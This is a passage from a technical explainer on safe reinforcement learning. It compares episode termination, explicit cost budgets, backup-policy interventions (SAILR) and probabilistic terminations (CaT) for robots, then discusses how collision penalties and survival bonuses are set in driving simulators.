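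A small grid world shows how well early termination works without this check. The grid has 36 squares, including 11 error states along two edges. One goal is close to the error states and the other is in the far corner. Each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0, so the only penalty for failure is losing the chance to reach a goal. Geibel and Wysotzki call this an implicit punishment.

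The risk threshold ω was 0.13. A policy that maximised reward alone had an average value of 0.46 and kept the risk below the threshold on 23 of the 25 squares that weren't error states. From the other two, the agent headed for the nearer, more dangerous goal, and the risk was too high. The safest possible policy met the threshold on all 25 squares but had an average value of 0.442. The combined method also met it on all 25, stopping at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6.

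In this grid, early termination alone almost satisfied the constraint. But the designer couldn't have known from the rewards that two squares were over the threshold, or whether a different grid would have had ten.

The paper's other example shows the opposite extreme. A controller sets the outflow of a tank over 16 time steps while the inflow varies at random. The reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and a target of 0.8, so it is never above zero. The tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. If it leaves this range, the episode ends and the reward is zero from then on.

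The controller can never earn a reward above zero, so it loses nothing when an episode ends early. Without a separate term for risk, the best policy is to keep the outflow at 0.8 and ignore the tank level. With average inflows, that would raise the level from 0.40 to 0.74 after four steps. Given how much the inflow varies, a rough calculation suggests that the level would be over the limit at that point in about 30 per cent of runs. All of the safety here therefore comes from the explicit constraint and none from early termination.

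Geibel and Wysotzki compared their controller with an earlier analytical method under two limits on the probability of a violation. At a limit of 20 per cent, the squared deviation from the target outflow was 0.0076 with their controller and 0.0123 with the analytical method. At 10 per cent, the figures were 0.020 and 0.048. Their controller did better partly because it reacts to the tank level, while the analytical method fixes the whole schedule in advance. When they trained a controller that also used a fixed schedule, it did slightly better than the analytical method at 20 per cent and worse at 10 per cent.

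*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent estimating risk from experience has to reach the error states repeatedly, which could mean car collisions, helicopter crashes or bankruptcies. Early termination has the same drawback, since the agent can't learn that a state is dangerous until some episodes have ended there. In a simulator these failures only waste time, but on real equipment the designer may want to end the episode before anything breaks.

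### Ending the episode before the violation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with a backup policy, μ, that can take over from the agent. The backup doesn't have to be good at the task. For a simple robot following a circular path between two walls, it brakes until the robot stops.

Before each action, their method, SAILR, estimates two risks. One is the risk of failing if the agent takes its chosen action $a$ and the backup controls the robot from then on. The other is the risk if the backup takes over immediately. The backup intervenes if the agent's action is riskier by more than a margin η (eta):

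$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The backup then steers the robot to safety, but in the agent's training data the episode ends at the intervention, with a small penalty and no later reward. As in an ET-MDP, an ordinary learning algorithm can train on these data, but here the episode ends before the violation.

This difference also keeps the agent from being penalized for bad luck. When an episode ends at a failure, the agent may receive the penalty even after a sensible action. SAILR ends the episode based on the action, whatever happens next. In every state, the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk, which doesn't trigger an intervention because it can't be riskier than the backup's action.

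The penalty can therefore be small. If all rewards are zero or more, any penalty below zero makes the best policy avoid interventions completely, because an agent that replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one avoids the penalty and keeps its chance of future rewards. Wagener and colleagues also show why this depends on an allowed action always being available. Without one, no single penalty is large enough for every task, because discounting shrinks the penalty when the episode ends late.

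The size of the penalty still matters for an agent that hasn't quite found the best policy. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the agent's value in the modified problem is ε (epsilon) below the best, removing the backup raises its probability of failing by at most ε divided by the size of the penalty. An agent that falls short by 0.01 could be up to 1 percentage point more likely to fail after training with a penalty of 1, or up to 10 points with a penalty of 0.1.

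The agent may also lose some reward because it never learns about actions that the backup prevents. With a penalty of 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P$$

where $P$ is the probability, weighted towards the near future, that the best policy would trigger an intervention. At γ = 0.99 and $P$ = 0.01, the limit is 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100.

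Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on the circling robot and on a two-legged cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Their comparison is fairer to the Lagrangian method than the maze comparison, because SAILR and the main Lagrangian baseline both used PPO. On the cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than any of the constrained algorithms, and its reward after training was about the same as CPO's. On the circling robot, it did better than all of them on reward, safety after training and violations during training.

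However, SAILR used information that the other methods lacked. Some versions used a model of the robot's physics to predict what the backup would do. Another used networks trained in advance on 10 million state-action pairs, while the main training lasted only about 2 million steps. Building a backup and estimating its risk may take more effort than training the agent.

The quality of the risk estimate mattered. In one version for the cheetah, the rule predicted the body's height only one step ahead and ended the episode if the height would leave a range slightly narrower than the safe one. Training produced no violations, but when the researchers removed the rule, the cheetah was consistently unsafe. They think that by the time the rule took effect, the cheetah sometimes had no action left that would avoid triggering it. Versions that looked 16 steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe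 without the rule. So a perfect safety record during training doesn't show that the agent will be safe once the rule that ends its episodes is gone.

### Which limits suit which method?

Early termination is a good substitute for an explicit constraint if no violation is acceptable, the agent can complete the task without crossing the limit, and it has nothing useful to learn beyond it. A robot arm that must never enter the space where a person is working is a good candidate. The agent must also expect positive return from continuing, unless $r_e$ makes termination worse than continuing.

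An explicit budget suits effects that are acceptable in small amounts, such as motor wear or time on rough ground. It can also account for the size of a violation, which early termination does not. If every policy sometimes fails by chance, a budget still lets the designer set a target failure rate.

A designer can combine the two by keeping early termination, tracking how often recent episodes end in failure, and lowering $r_e$ whenever that rate is above the target. A Lagrangian method does this automatically if its constraint counts each failure as 1. However, it can only make the agent more cautious than early termination alone would, because the multiplier can't go below zero, and the implicit penalty from termination remains even when the multiplier is zero.

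The two gaits from earlier show how this could waste a budget. The fast gait has a 0.001 chance of falling on each step, so it falls in about one in twenty episodes if a time limit truncates them after 50 steps. Even if the designer accepts that rate, the implicit penalty alone makes the careful gait the better choice at γ = 0.999, so the walker will choose it and leave the budget unused. If the walker could get up quickly, a CMDP that didn't end episodes on falls would let it run.

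An intervention such as SAILR makes sense when violations during training can cause damage, as they can on a real robot. It needs a backup policy that is reliably safe from the starting state and a way to predict danger early enough to act.

Any method that ends the episode at every violation also becomes harder to use as the number of limits grows. Suppose a robot has 60 limits and an untrained policy has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each one on any step, independently of the others. Each step would have about a 95 per cent chance of breaking at least one limit, so most episodes would end on the first step.

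## What if a violation ends the episode only sometimes?

In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged research robot, with more than 60 limits, including limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of each of its 12 joints. Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), still penalises violations through the loss of future reward, but the loss can be partial, and larger violations remove a larger share of that reward.

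### From a violation to a probability

At each step, CaT calculates a termination probability δ (delta):

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it stays within the limit. The running maximum $c_i^{\max}$ tracks the largest recent violations of that limit, and $p_i^{\max}$ is a ceiling that the designer chooses. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1.

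Solo-12's motors should apply no more than 3 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. Suppose one applies 3.6 Nm when the running maximum is 1.2 Nm and the ceiling is 0.25. The violation is 0.6 Nm, half the running maximum, so δ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Dividing by the running maximum lets CaT compare limits with different units. Solo-12's limit on joint acceleration is 800 radians per second squared, so without the division, a 10 per cent excess in acceleration would count as 80 and a 20 per cent excess in torque as 0.6. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to a spacecraft that catches and steadies a tumbling object, gives the same reason for the division.

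After each batch of experience, CaT moves the running maximum part of the way towards the largest violation in that batch. As the robot improves, its worst violations shrink and the same excess torque produces a higher δ. If the running maximum fell to 0.6 Nm, δ in the example would double to 0.25. But one freak collision can raise the running maximum so far that ordinary violations produce a δ close to zero. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) reduces this effect by taking the square root of each violation first. A violation one-hundredth the size of the running maximum then gives a ratio of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

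The formula uses only the largest of the probabilities. If 30 limits each gave a probability of 10 per cent and CaT treated them as independent, the combined probability would be 96 per cent. With the maximum it stays at 10 per cent, so a designer can add limits without making termination almost certain. But a robot already breaking one limit badly loses nothing more by breaking others less badly.

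### Losing part of the future

CaT doesn't draw a random number to decide whether the episode ends. It uses the average outcome, which multiplies the current reward and all later reward by $1-\delta$. The learning target becomes

$$y = (1-\delta)\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

When δ = 0, the target is the same as for an ordinary step that continues. When δ = 1, the target is zero, which is slightly harsher than ordinary early termination because the robot also loses the reward for the current step. If $r + \gamma V(s')$ is 50, the torque violation in the example lowers the target by 6.25.

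Losses compound over successive steps. Ten such violations in a row leave $0.875^{10}$, or about 26 per cent, of the later reward, before ordinary discounting.

When δ is above zero, the simulator lets the robot carry on from where it is instead of resetting it. The robot's next steps enter the training data as usual, so it can practise getting back within its limits. CaT still penalises the violation, but the robot benefits from reducing it even partly. Lowering the torque from 3.6 to 3.3 Nm halves δ, even though the motor is still over the limit.

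Adding CaT to PPO, the usual algorithm for training legged robots, takes a few lines of code. After collecting a batch, the program calculates δ for every step, multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$, and stores δ in the "done" flag, which normally holds only 0 or 1. (One sentence in the paper describes multiplying the rewards by δ, but its algorithm and formula both use $1-\delta$.) The rest of PPO only has to accept a fraction in that flag.

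### Why the rewards can't be negative

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ shrinks negative returns as well as positive ones, so the agent would again benefit from violations when its return is negative. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative, and note that a designer can adapt any reward that has a lower bound, which only requires adding a constant.

In SoloParkour, the Solo-12 robot learns to climb, leap and crawl. Its reward is its speed in the commanded direction, up to the commanded speed, so moving backwards earns a negative reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues add a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and set any negative total to zero. A robot sliding backwards at 0.3 metres per second therefore receives 0.2, and one sliding at 0.8 receives 0 instead of −0.3.

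As in the walker experiments by Reda and colleagues, the bonus also rewards standing still. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot earns 1 per step by walking at 0.5 metres per second. Walking forever without violations is worth 100, and standing still is worth 50. With a constant δ of 0.01 while walking, the value of walking would drop to just under 50, so the robot would do better to stand still.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain what the constant does. They treat each step as having a probability $1-\delta$ of survival and ask whether the robot has survived up to a random moment, with early moments more likely in proportion to the discount. Let $J(r)$ be the return after all the scaling. Adding a constant $b$ to every reward gives

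$$(1-\gamma)\,J(r+b) = (1-\gamma)\,J(r) + b\,\Pr(\text{survival})$$

This has the same form as a Lagrangian for keeping the survival probability above a chosen level, with $b$ as the multiplier. A designer who adds 0.5 just to avoid negative rewards therefore also sets how heavily the objective penalizes violations. An algorithm could instead adjust $b$ during training until the robot reached the chosen survival probability, but a single multiplier for all the limits can't enforce a separate budget for each.

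### Hard and soft limits

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the ceiling $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for limits the robot should never break, which they call hard constraints. These cover collisions of the knees or body and excessive force on the feet. All other limits are soft, with a ceiling that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Some of these protect the motors, and others make the robot walk naturally.

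The low ceiling on termination probability matters most early in training. Suppose an untrained robot receives a reward of 1 per step but violates some constraint by as much as the running maximum at every step. At γ = 0.99, its return is about 16 with a ceiling of 0.05 and about 3 with a ceiling of 0.25. With a ceiling of 1, its return is zero no matter how fast it moves.

Even with a ceiling of 1, the formula scales δ by the size of the violation, so not every violation is certain to end the episode. A foot that exceeds its force limit by 5 newtons, when the running maximum is 20, gives a δ of 0.25. Only a yes-or-no violation, such as knee contact, always gives 1. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* uses the same formula but describes any hard violation as removing all later reward, which is not true of its foot-force limit.

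The lunar study more clearly describes soft limits as preferences rather than guarantees. If a robot's expected future reward is 100 and a violation ends the episode with probability δ = 0.001, the violation reduces that expected reward by only 0.1, so the robot will accept any violation that gains it more than 0.1.

The lunar robot's speed limit shows such a trade-off. The robot, which has four legs and an arm, must bring its gripper to a target up to 2.5 metres away within a 10-second episode. Its speed limit is 0.25 metres per second, so it can reach the farthest targets only by travelling at the limit the whole time. In simulation, the trained robot exceeded the limit 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent for a robot trained without the limit.

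Other soft limits had a stronger effect. A robot trained with only the hard limits broke the knee-torque limit 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.006 per cent for a robot trained with all the hard and soft limits. The robot trained with all the limits broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated episodes on easy ground. These figures measure how often the robots broke a limit, but not by how much.

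The researchers could count violations over the full 10 seconds because the simulation continued after each one. Ordinary early termination would have stopped the count. *LOCU* (2026) presents another method for training legged robots under several constraints. It freezes a fallen robot's state and reward until the time limit so that ending the episode doesn't distort the measured costs.

### Does a partial penalty work better?

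Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four ways of training a simulated Solo-12 to follow speed commands on flat ground, each with four training runs:

| Method | Average total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation gives δ = 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| CaT with every ceiling set to 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a constrained method | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

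They suggest that hard termination failed because an untrained robot always breaks at least one limit. Every step then has a δ of 1 and a reward of zero, so the algorithm cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones.

CaT failed in the same way when every ceiling was set to 1, even though, as described, it still gave smaller violations a smaller δ. Grading the penalty was therefore not enough here. The ceiling also had to be low, probably because, with more than 60 limits, at least one violation is likely to be near its running maximum at any moment.

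The first row is a weak test of the early-terminated MDP that Sun and colleagues proposed, because Chane-Sane and colleagues put a yes-or-no δ into their own method without Sun's cost budget, termination reward or context model. This simple version of hard termination fails on a robot with dozens of limits, but a more complete version might do better.

N-P3O is a normalised form of Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which adds a penalty for each constraint to PPO's objective:

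$$L = L_{\text{reward}} - \sum_j \kappa_j \max(0,\, L_j)$$

The term $L_j$ estimates how far the updated policy would exceed the budget for cost $j$, and $\kappa_j$ is a fixed weight. If the estimated cost is within the budget, the penalty is zero. "Normalised" means the algorithm rescales its estimates for reward and each cost to a common range before combining them. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a humanoid with this method.

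To calculate $L_j$, the algorithm must estimate the future cost for each constraint as well as the future reward. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by using one network to estimate all the costs. Its method replaces the penalty with a barrier that grows steeply as the expected cost approaches its budget, and temporarily relaxes any budget that the current policy can't yet meet. Kim, Oh and colleagues used it to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot under more than ten constraints, with only three reward terms. CaT doesn't need separate cost estimates because a single value function accounts for both rewards and violations.

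The comparison between CaT and N-P3O has some weaknesses. Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote their own version of N-P3O, borrowing techniques from Kim and colleagues and another team, and researchers may tune a rival method less thoroughly than their own. Their version struggled to converge, so they turned two of its constraints, on the timing and number of foot contacts, into rewards. They also stopped training after 2,000 rounds, about an hour on one GPU. They think CaT may simply learn faster, in which case a longer run could narrow the gap.

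Similar methods have done well elsewhere. *ECO* (2026), which limits the energy a humanoid uses while walking, compares four constrained algorithms. Two of them, P3O and PPO-Lagrangian, kept violations low with little tuning, and PPO-Lagrangian learned faster and more steadily. The 8 per cent in the table may therefore reflect one implementation more than constrained methods in general.

### Stairs, a slope and a platform

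Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran their trained policies on a physical Solo-12, using motion-capture cameras to track its position on a known obstacle course. In one version of the task, the robot earned reward for following the commanded velocity. In the other, failing to follow the command was treated like any other constraint violation. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts, ten for each of four training runs. The figures in brackets show how often any joint exceeded the torque limit.

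| Obstacle | Task as a reward | Task as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forwards | 100% (0.08%) | 97.5% (0.5%) |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% (0.3%) | 85% (1.8%) |
| Slope | 97.5% (0.3%) | 95% (1.2%) |
| Platform | 77.5% (1.1%) | 85% (3.4%) |
| Average | 79.4% (0.5%) | 90.6% (1.7%) |

Most of the difference in average success comes from the sideways stairs, which are harder because the robot's terrain map shows less of what lies ahead. When the task was a reward, the robot often refused to climb them because it could avoid the risk of violations by giving up some reward. But refusing counted as a violation when the task was a constraint.

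Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the task constraint makes the robot more likely to try unsafe movements. The maximum in the formula may also contribute, because when the robot is already failing to follow its command, a smaller torque violation adds no further penalty. Either explanation would fit the higher rate of torque violations on every obstacle.

Limits on style could also lower success. The robot normally had to keep its body level and lift its feet in a regular pattern only on flat ground. Enforcing these rules everywhere reduced average success to 34.4 per cent. Success on the platform fell to 17.5 per cent, because a robot can't keep its body level while climbing a platform almost as high as itself.

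In SoloParkour, the same robot used a camera instead of motion capture. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a policy that was given the exact shape of the terrain, then used its experience to help train a second policy that received only depth images. Because the second policy's training reuses old data, they stored the size of each violation and recalculated δ each time they reused it. On the physical robot, the policy climbed a 40-centimetre step in 85 per cent of attempts, leapt a 35-centimetre gap in 70 per cent, and crawled under an obstacle every time.

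They also trained the camera policy without CaT. In simulation, it got further over the obstacles but broke the limits far more often, so they considered it unsuitable for the real robot. The policy trained with CaT respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which may have damaged them. They had not included a battery limit in the simulation or the constraints, so the robot lost no reward for exceeding it.

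### Tests and changes by other researchers

Other robot projects have since adopted CaT, including *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) and an earlier version of the lunar study, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a humanoid to walk smoothly, with CaT as one of the baselines for their own method, DeCap. The table shows the share of simulated steps on which at least one joint broke a limit. "Action rate" is how fast the commands to the joints change.

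| Method | Upper-body acceleration | Upper-body action rate | Lower-body acceleration | Lower-body action rate | Reward for following commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT | 0.31% | 1.43% | 0.18% | 0.25% | 34.2 |
| Barrier method (N-IPO) | 0.89% | 0.15% | 3.22% | 1.22% | 32.0 |
| Smoothness penalties in the reward | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.16% | 0.31% | 36.0 |
| DeCap | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.13% | 35.0 |

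CaT beat the barrier method on most measures, but ordinary smoothness penalties beat CaT on all but one. So a well-chosen reward can match or beat CaT, at least for smoothness on flat ground.

The test put CaT at a disadvantage, though. Panchal and colleagues applied the looser limits meant for the legs to the whole body when they tested CaT. DeCap had much tighter limits for the arms, with an action-rate limit of 5 radians per second instead of 20. This difference may largely explain CaT's 1.43 per cent for the upper body. A designer could give CaT separate limits for arms and legs without changing its formula.

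DeCap also begins to penalise a movement before it reaches the limit. Between 70 and 100 per cent of the limit, its termination probability is

$$\delta = p^{\max}\big(1-(1-u)^2\big)$$

where $u$ rises from 0 to 1 across that range. With a ceiling of 0.25, a joint at 85 per cent of its limit gives a δ of about 0.19. That is more than CaT gave Solo-12 for exceeding its torque limit by 20 per cent in the earlier example. Past the limit, δ rises from 0.25 towards 1, so the ceiling applies only to the approach.

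Most of the improvement in upper-body smoothness came from DeCap's separate limits and steeper penalty for violations. They cut the upper body's average action rate from 1.63 with CaT to 0.83, and adding the early penalty lowered it to 0.65. Starting the penalty at 50 per cent of the limit made training collapse, with more violations and less reward. On a physical humanoid, CaT and the smoothness penalties gave similar results. DeCap moved the arms more smoothly than either, but the action rate of the legs differed little.

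Milosevic and colleagues show that methods of this kind can't generally replace a budget on total cost. After 50 of the torque violations from the first example, later rewards count for only about 0.1 per cent of their full value. Another 450 violations would hardly change the return measured from the start of the episode, but a budget would count every one. They also construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the survival probability stays the same while the total cost grows without limit.

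They recommend survival-based penalties for limits that apply at each moment, such as the force on a joint, and budgets for quantities that add up, such as fuel. For the first kind, they trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, and the probability of ending the episode grew with the sum of its violations. It walked about as realistically as one trained with an established method for muscle-driven bodies, and it reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the other. On a set of standard safety tasks that use budgets, the method worked well only where the pattern of violations made survival a good guide to the total counted against the budget.

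## Should a collision end a simulated drive?

When a simulated car hits something, the designer can end the episode, end it and subtract a penalty, or record a cost and let the car drive on. These options penalize a crash by very different amounts. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collisions among the common reasons for ending an episode, but real drivers often carry on after a scrape.

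### Rewards, costs and endings in MetaDrive

MetaDrive supports all three options through its settings. In its basic environment, the car earns 1 for every metre it moves forward, plus up to 0.1 per step for speed. Certain events replace that reward and end the episode:

| Event | Reward for that step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | +10 | 0 |
| Leaves the road | −5 | 1 |
| Hits another vehicle | −5 | 1 |
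| Hits an object, such as a traffic cone | −5 | 1 |

Hitting a person or a building also ends the episode, but the reward code printed in the documentation has no penalty for either. The car loses only its future reward. (The documentation also lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, which the printed cost code never applies.)

In MetaDrive's separate environment for research on safety constraints, a car that hits a vehicle or an object incurs a cost and keeps driving. According to the documentation, this environment is for studying safety in extremely dangerous traffic, where ending the episode at every crash would make training too hard.

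### The price of a crash along the route

Suppose the car covers one metre per step, and ignore the small speed reward. A crash that ends the episode costs the car 5, the reward for the rest of the route and the 10 for arriving:

| Distance left | Loss without discounting | Loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 514 | 104 |
| 50 m | 64 | 50 |
| 5 m | 19 | 19 |
| 1 m | 15 | 15 |

If the designer kept the penalty of 5 but let the car drive on undamaged, a crash anywhere on the route would reduce the total reward by about 6, the penalty plus the reward for the lost metre of progress.

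Without discounting, a crash with 500 metres to go reduces the return by 34 times as much as the same crash with one metre to go, because the agent loses more future reward. Discounting evens out the loss over most of a long route, but the loss still shrinks near the end. The arrival reward and the crash penalty keep it from falling below 15. Without that reward and penalty, a crash on the last metre would reduce the return by only 1, and an agent could increase its expected return by risking a crash to save a few seconds.

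### Is a crash better than staying parked?

A designer can also check whether the total penalty for a crash is reasonable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published reward functions by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Most people would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

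MetaDrive's default rewards also fail this test. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 495, while a parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes earns more than a parked car if it has driven more than about 5 metres.

If driving earns positive rewards and parking earns zero, ending the episode at a collision isn't enough to make crashing worse than staying parked. The car that crashes still earns more in total because it keeps the rewards from before the crash. Only an explicit penalty for the collision can reverse that ranking.

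Passing the test isn't enough either, because a reward function could rank a certain crash below parking but still accept a very high risk of one. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate the crash rate at which driving and parking have equal returns. If $p$ is the probability of a successful trip and $G$ is the return, the two are equal when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

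Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

Since the crashed trip covers half the route, the distance driven per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of the route}$$

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip has a return of 100, a trip that crashes halfway has a return of −100, and parking has a return of 0. Driving and parking have the same average return if the driver completes one trip per crash, or crashes once every 15 kilometres. With these returns, a driver who crashes more often than that should stay parked, but one who crashes every 20 kilometres should drive.

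For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres or so in the US, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in more difficult traffic such as San Francisco's. To break even at those rates, the crashed trip in the example would need a return of about −8 million or −248,000, respectively.

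None of the published reward functions came close. The strictest one that Knox and colleagues examined would still favour driving over parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. (One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

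These figures don't predict how often a trained car will crash. An agent that can drive safely will usually do so, because a safe trip has a higher return than crashing or parking. Cornelisse and colleagues give each agent 1 for reaching its goal, subtract 0.75 for each collision, and let it drive on afterwards. An agent that collides once on the way still finishes with 0.25, which is better than staying parked. Yet after training, only 0.44 per cent of the agents in an average test scene collided. The break-even rate matters more when the agent can't drive safely, or when taking a risk raises its return.

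Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, although nearly all the research they reviewed uses it during training. Suppose a car earns 1 per step and crashes on step 500 with a penalty of 1,000. Its undiscounted return is −500, so this reward function passes the parking test. At γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks the penalty to less than 7 and the return from the start of the trip is about +93, so an agent trained with that discount factor would still set out.

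A very large penalty can also stop an agent from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes so often that it may learn to stay still, and then it never gets the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level during training. The implicit penalty from ending an episode already grows as the car improves, but it can never exceed the value of the rest of the trip, which is far too small to make the car crash as rarely as human drivers do.

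### Rewarding only progress along the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, rely mainly on the implicit penalty. Their car earns reward only for completing its route, and the reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, so the whole route is worth at most 100. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a minor violation. The speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Another factor drops to 0.5 if a simple forecast shows a collision within a second. A car that covers 0.1 per cent of the route at 4 km/h over the limit earns 0.05, or 0.025 if a collision is also forecast.

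The episode ends if the car commits a serious violation, which means colliding with anything, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from its route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. The termination penalty $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights, and 0 for the other violations. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that an untrained car isn't penalised for starting to drive.

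Most of the penalty for a mid-route crash is lost future reward. The trained car averaged 16.4 km/h in tests. At that speed, with ten decisions a second and the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the discounted future reward is about 4.6 when much of a 1-kilometre route remains. It falls to about 1.8 with five seconds to go, and below $T$ in the last two and a half seconds. On a 2-kilometre route, each metre adds half as much reward, so the mid-route loss is only about 2.3. A longer route therefore reduces the loss from a crash here, because the reward measures progress as a percentage, whereas in the undiscounted MetaDrive example it increases the loss from an early crash.

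This reward also fails the parking test. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway earns 49 and one that never moves earns 0. Raising $T$ above 50 would make the crash score lower than staying still, but it would also discourage an untrained car from moving.

In nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, the low cost of a late crash caused a practical problem. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. Once it has finished, it has no more reward to lose, and Jaeger and colleagues found that their cars drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. They solved this with a survival bonus:

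$$r_t^* = (1-s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

With $s$ = 0.6 and $N$ = 150 steps, the bonus is 0.4 per step. Surviving the full 15 seconds earns 60, and completing the route earns up to 40. A car that finishes the route after 10 seconds would now lose the remaining 20 if it crashed immediately. The bonus left to earn also shrinks towards the end, to 4 with one second left, but it no longer drops to zero when the car arrives.

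### Does a simpler reward produce better driving?

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the more detailed one used by Roach, an earlier system for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's reward adds terms for matching the speed, position and direction that hand-written rules calculate. This gives the car more guidance, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. Some cars learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light earned a steady reward for having the correct speed.

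The researchers trained cars with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes (the number of samples the algorithm uses for each adjustment of the network). Scores are out of 100 and combine the share of the route completed with deductions for violations, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's reward worked better with small mini-batches. With large ones, the car stayed still on many routes, which earned the rewards for position and direction without the risks of driving. The car earns nothing for standing still under CaRL's reward, so this problem doesn't arise.

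The comparison shows that the choice of reward affects how well a car learns from larger mini-batches. It doesn't show whether ending the episode at a collision helps, because no car trained with CaRL's reward could continue after one. Roach also ends an episode if the car strays 3.5 metres from a prescribed lane, while CaRL lets it choose its own lane. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch size, they also collected four times as much experience before each round of updates. The car with Roach's reward was just starting to accelerate when training ended, so it may have needed longer.

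At their better mini-batch sizes, the two rewards are only 4 points apart, and the scores for Roach's reward varied by about 7 points between runs. The final CaRL system scored 64 points and the original Roach settings scored 22, but CaRL trained on 300 million samples instead of 10 million and had a wider view of the road. Large mini-batches make it practical to train on that much data, so the reward contributed indirectly. CaRL beat PlanT, which learns by imitating another driver, by 2 points. A rule-based driver with extra information about each test scenario scored 73.

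On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best earlier purely learned system scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based one scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version with a more complex reward, which added separate terms for comfort, speed and distance from a collision in the same proportions as nuPlan's own scoring. It scored higher, at 93.9 and 93.1, although it also trained on twice as many samples. In preliminary tests on CARLA, the car drove worse with this reward because it could earn those terms by standing still. In nuPlan, the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it can't avoid driving.

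### Stop, remove or drive on

Several recent projects use self-play, which means they train all the cars in a scene together, so the agents learn by driving among copies of themselves. In these simulations, a designer who ends a crashed car's episode must also decide whether the car stays on the road.

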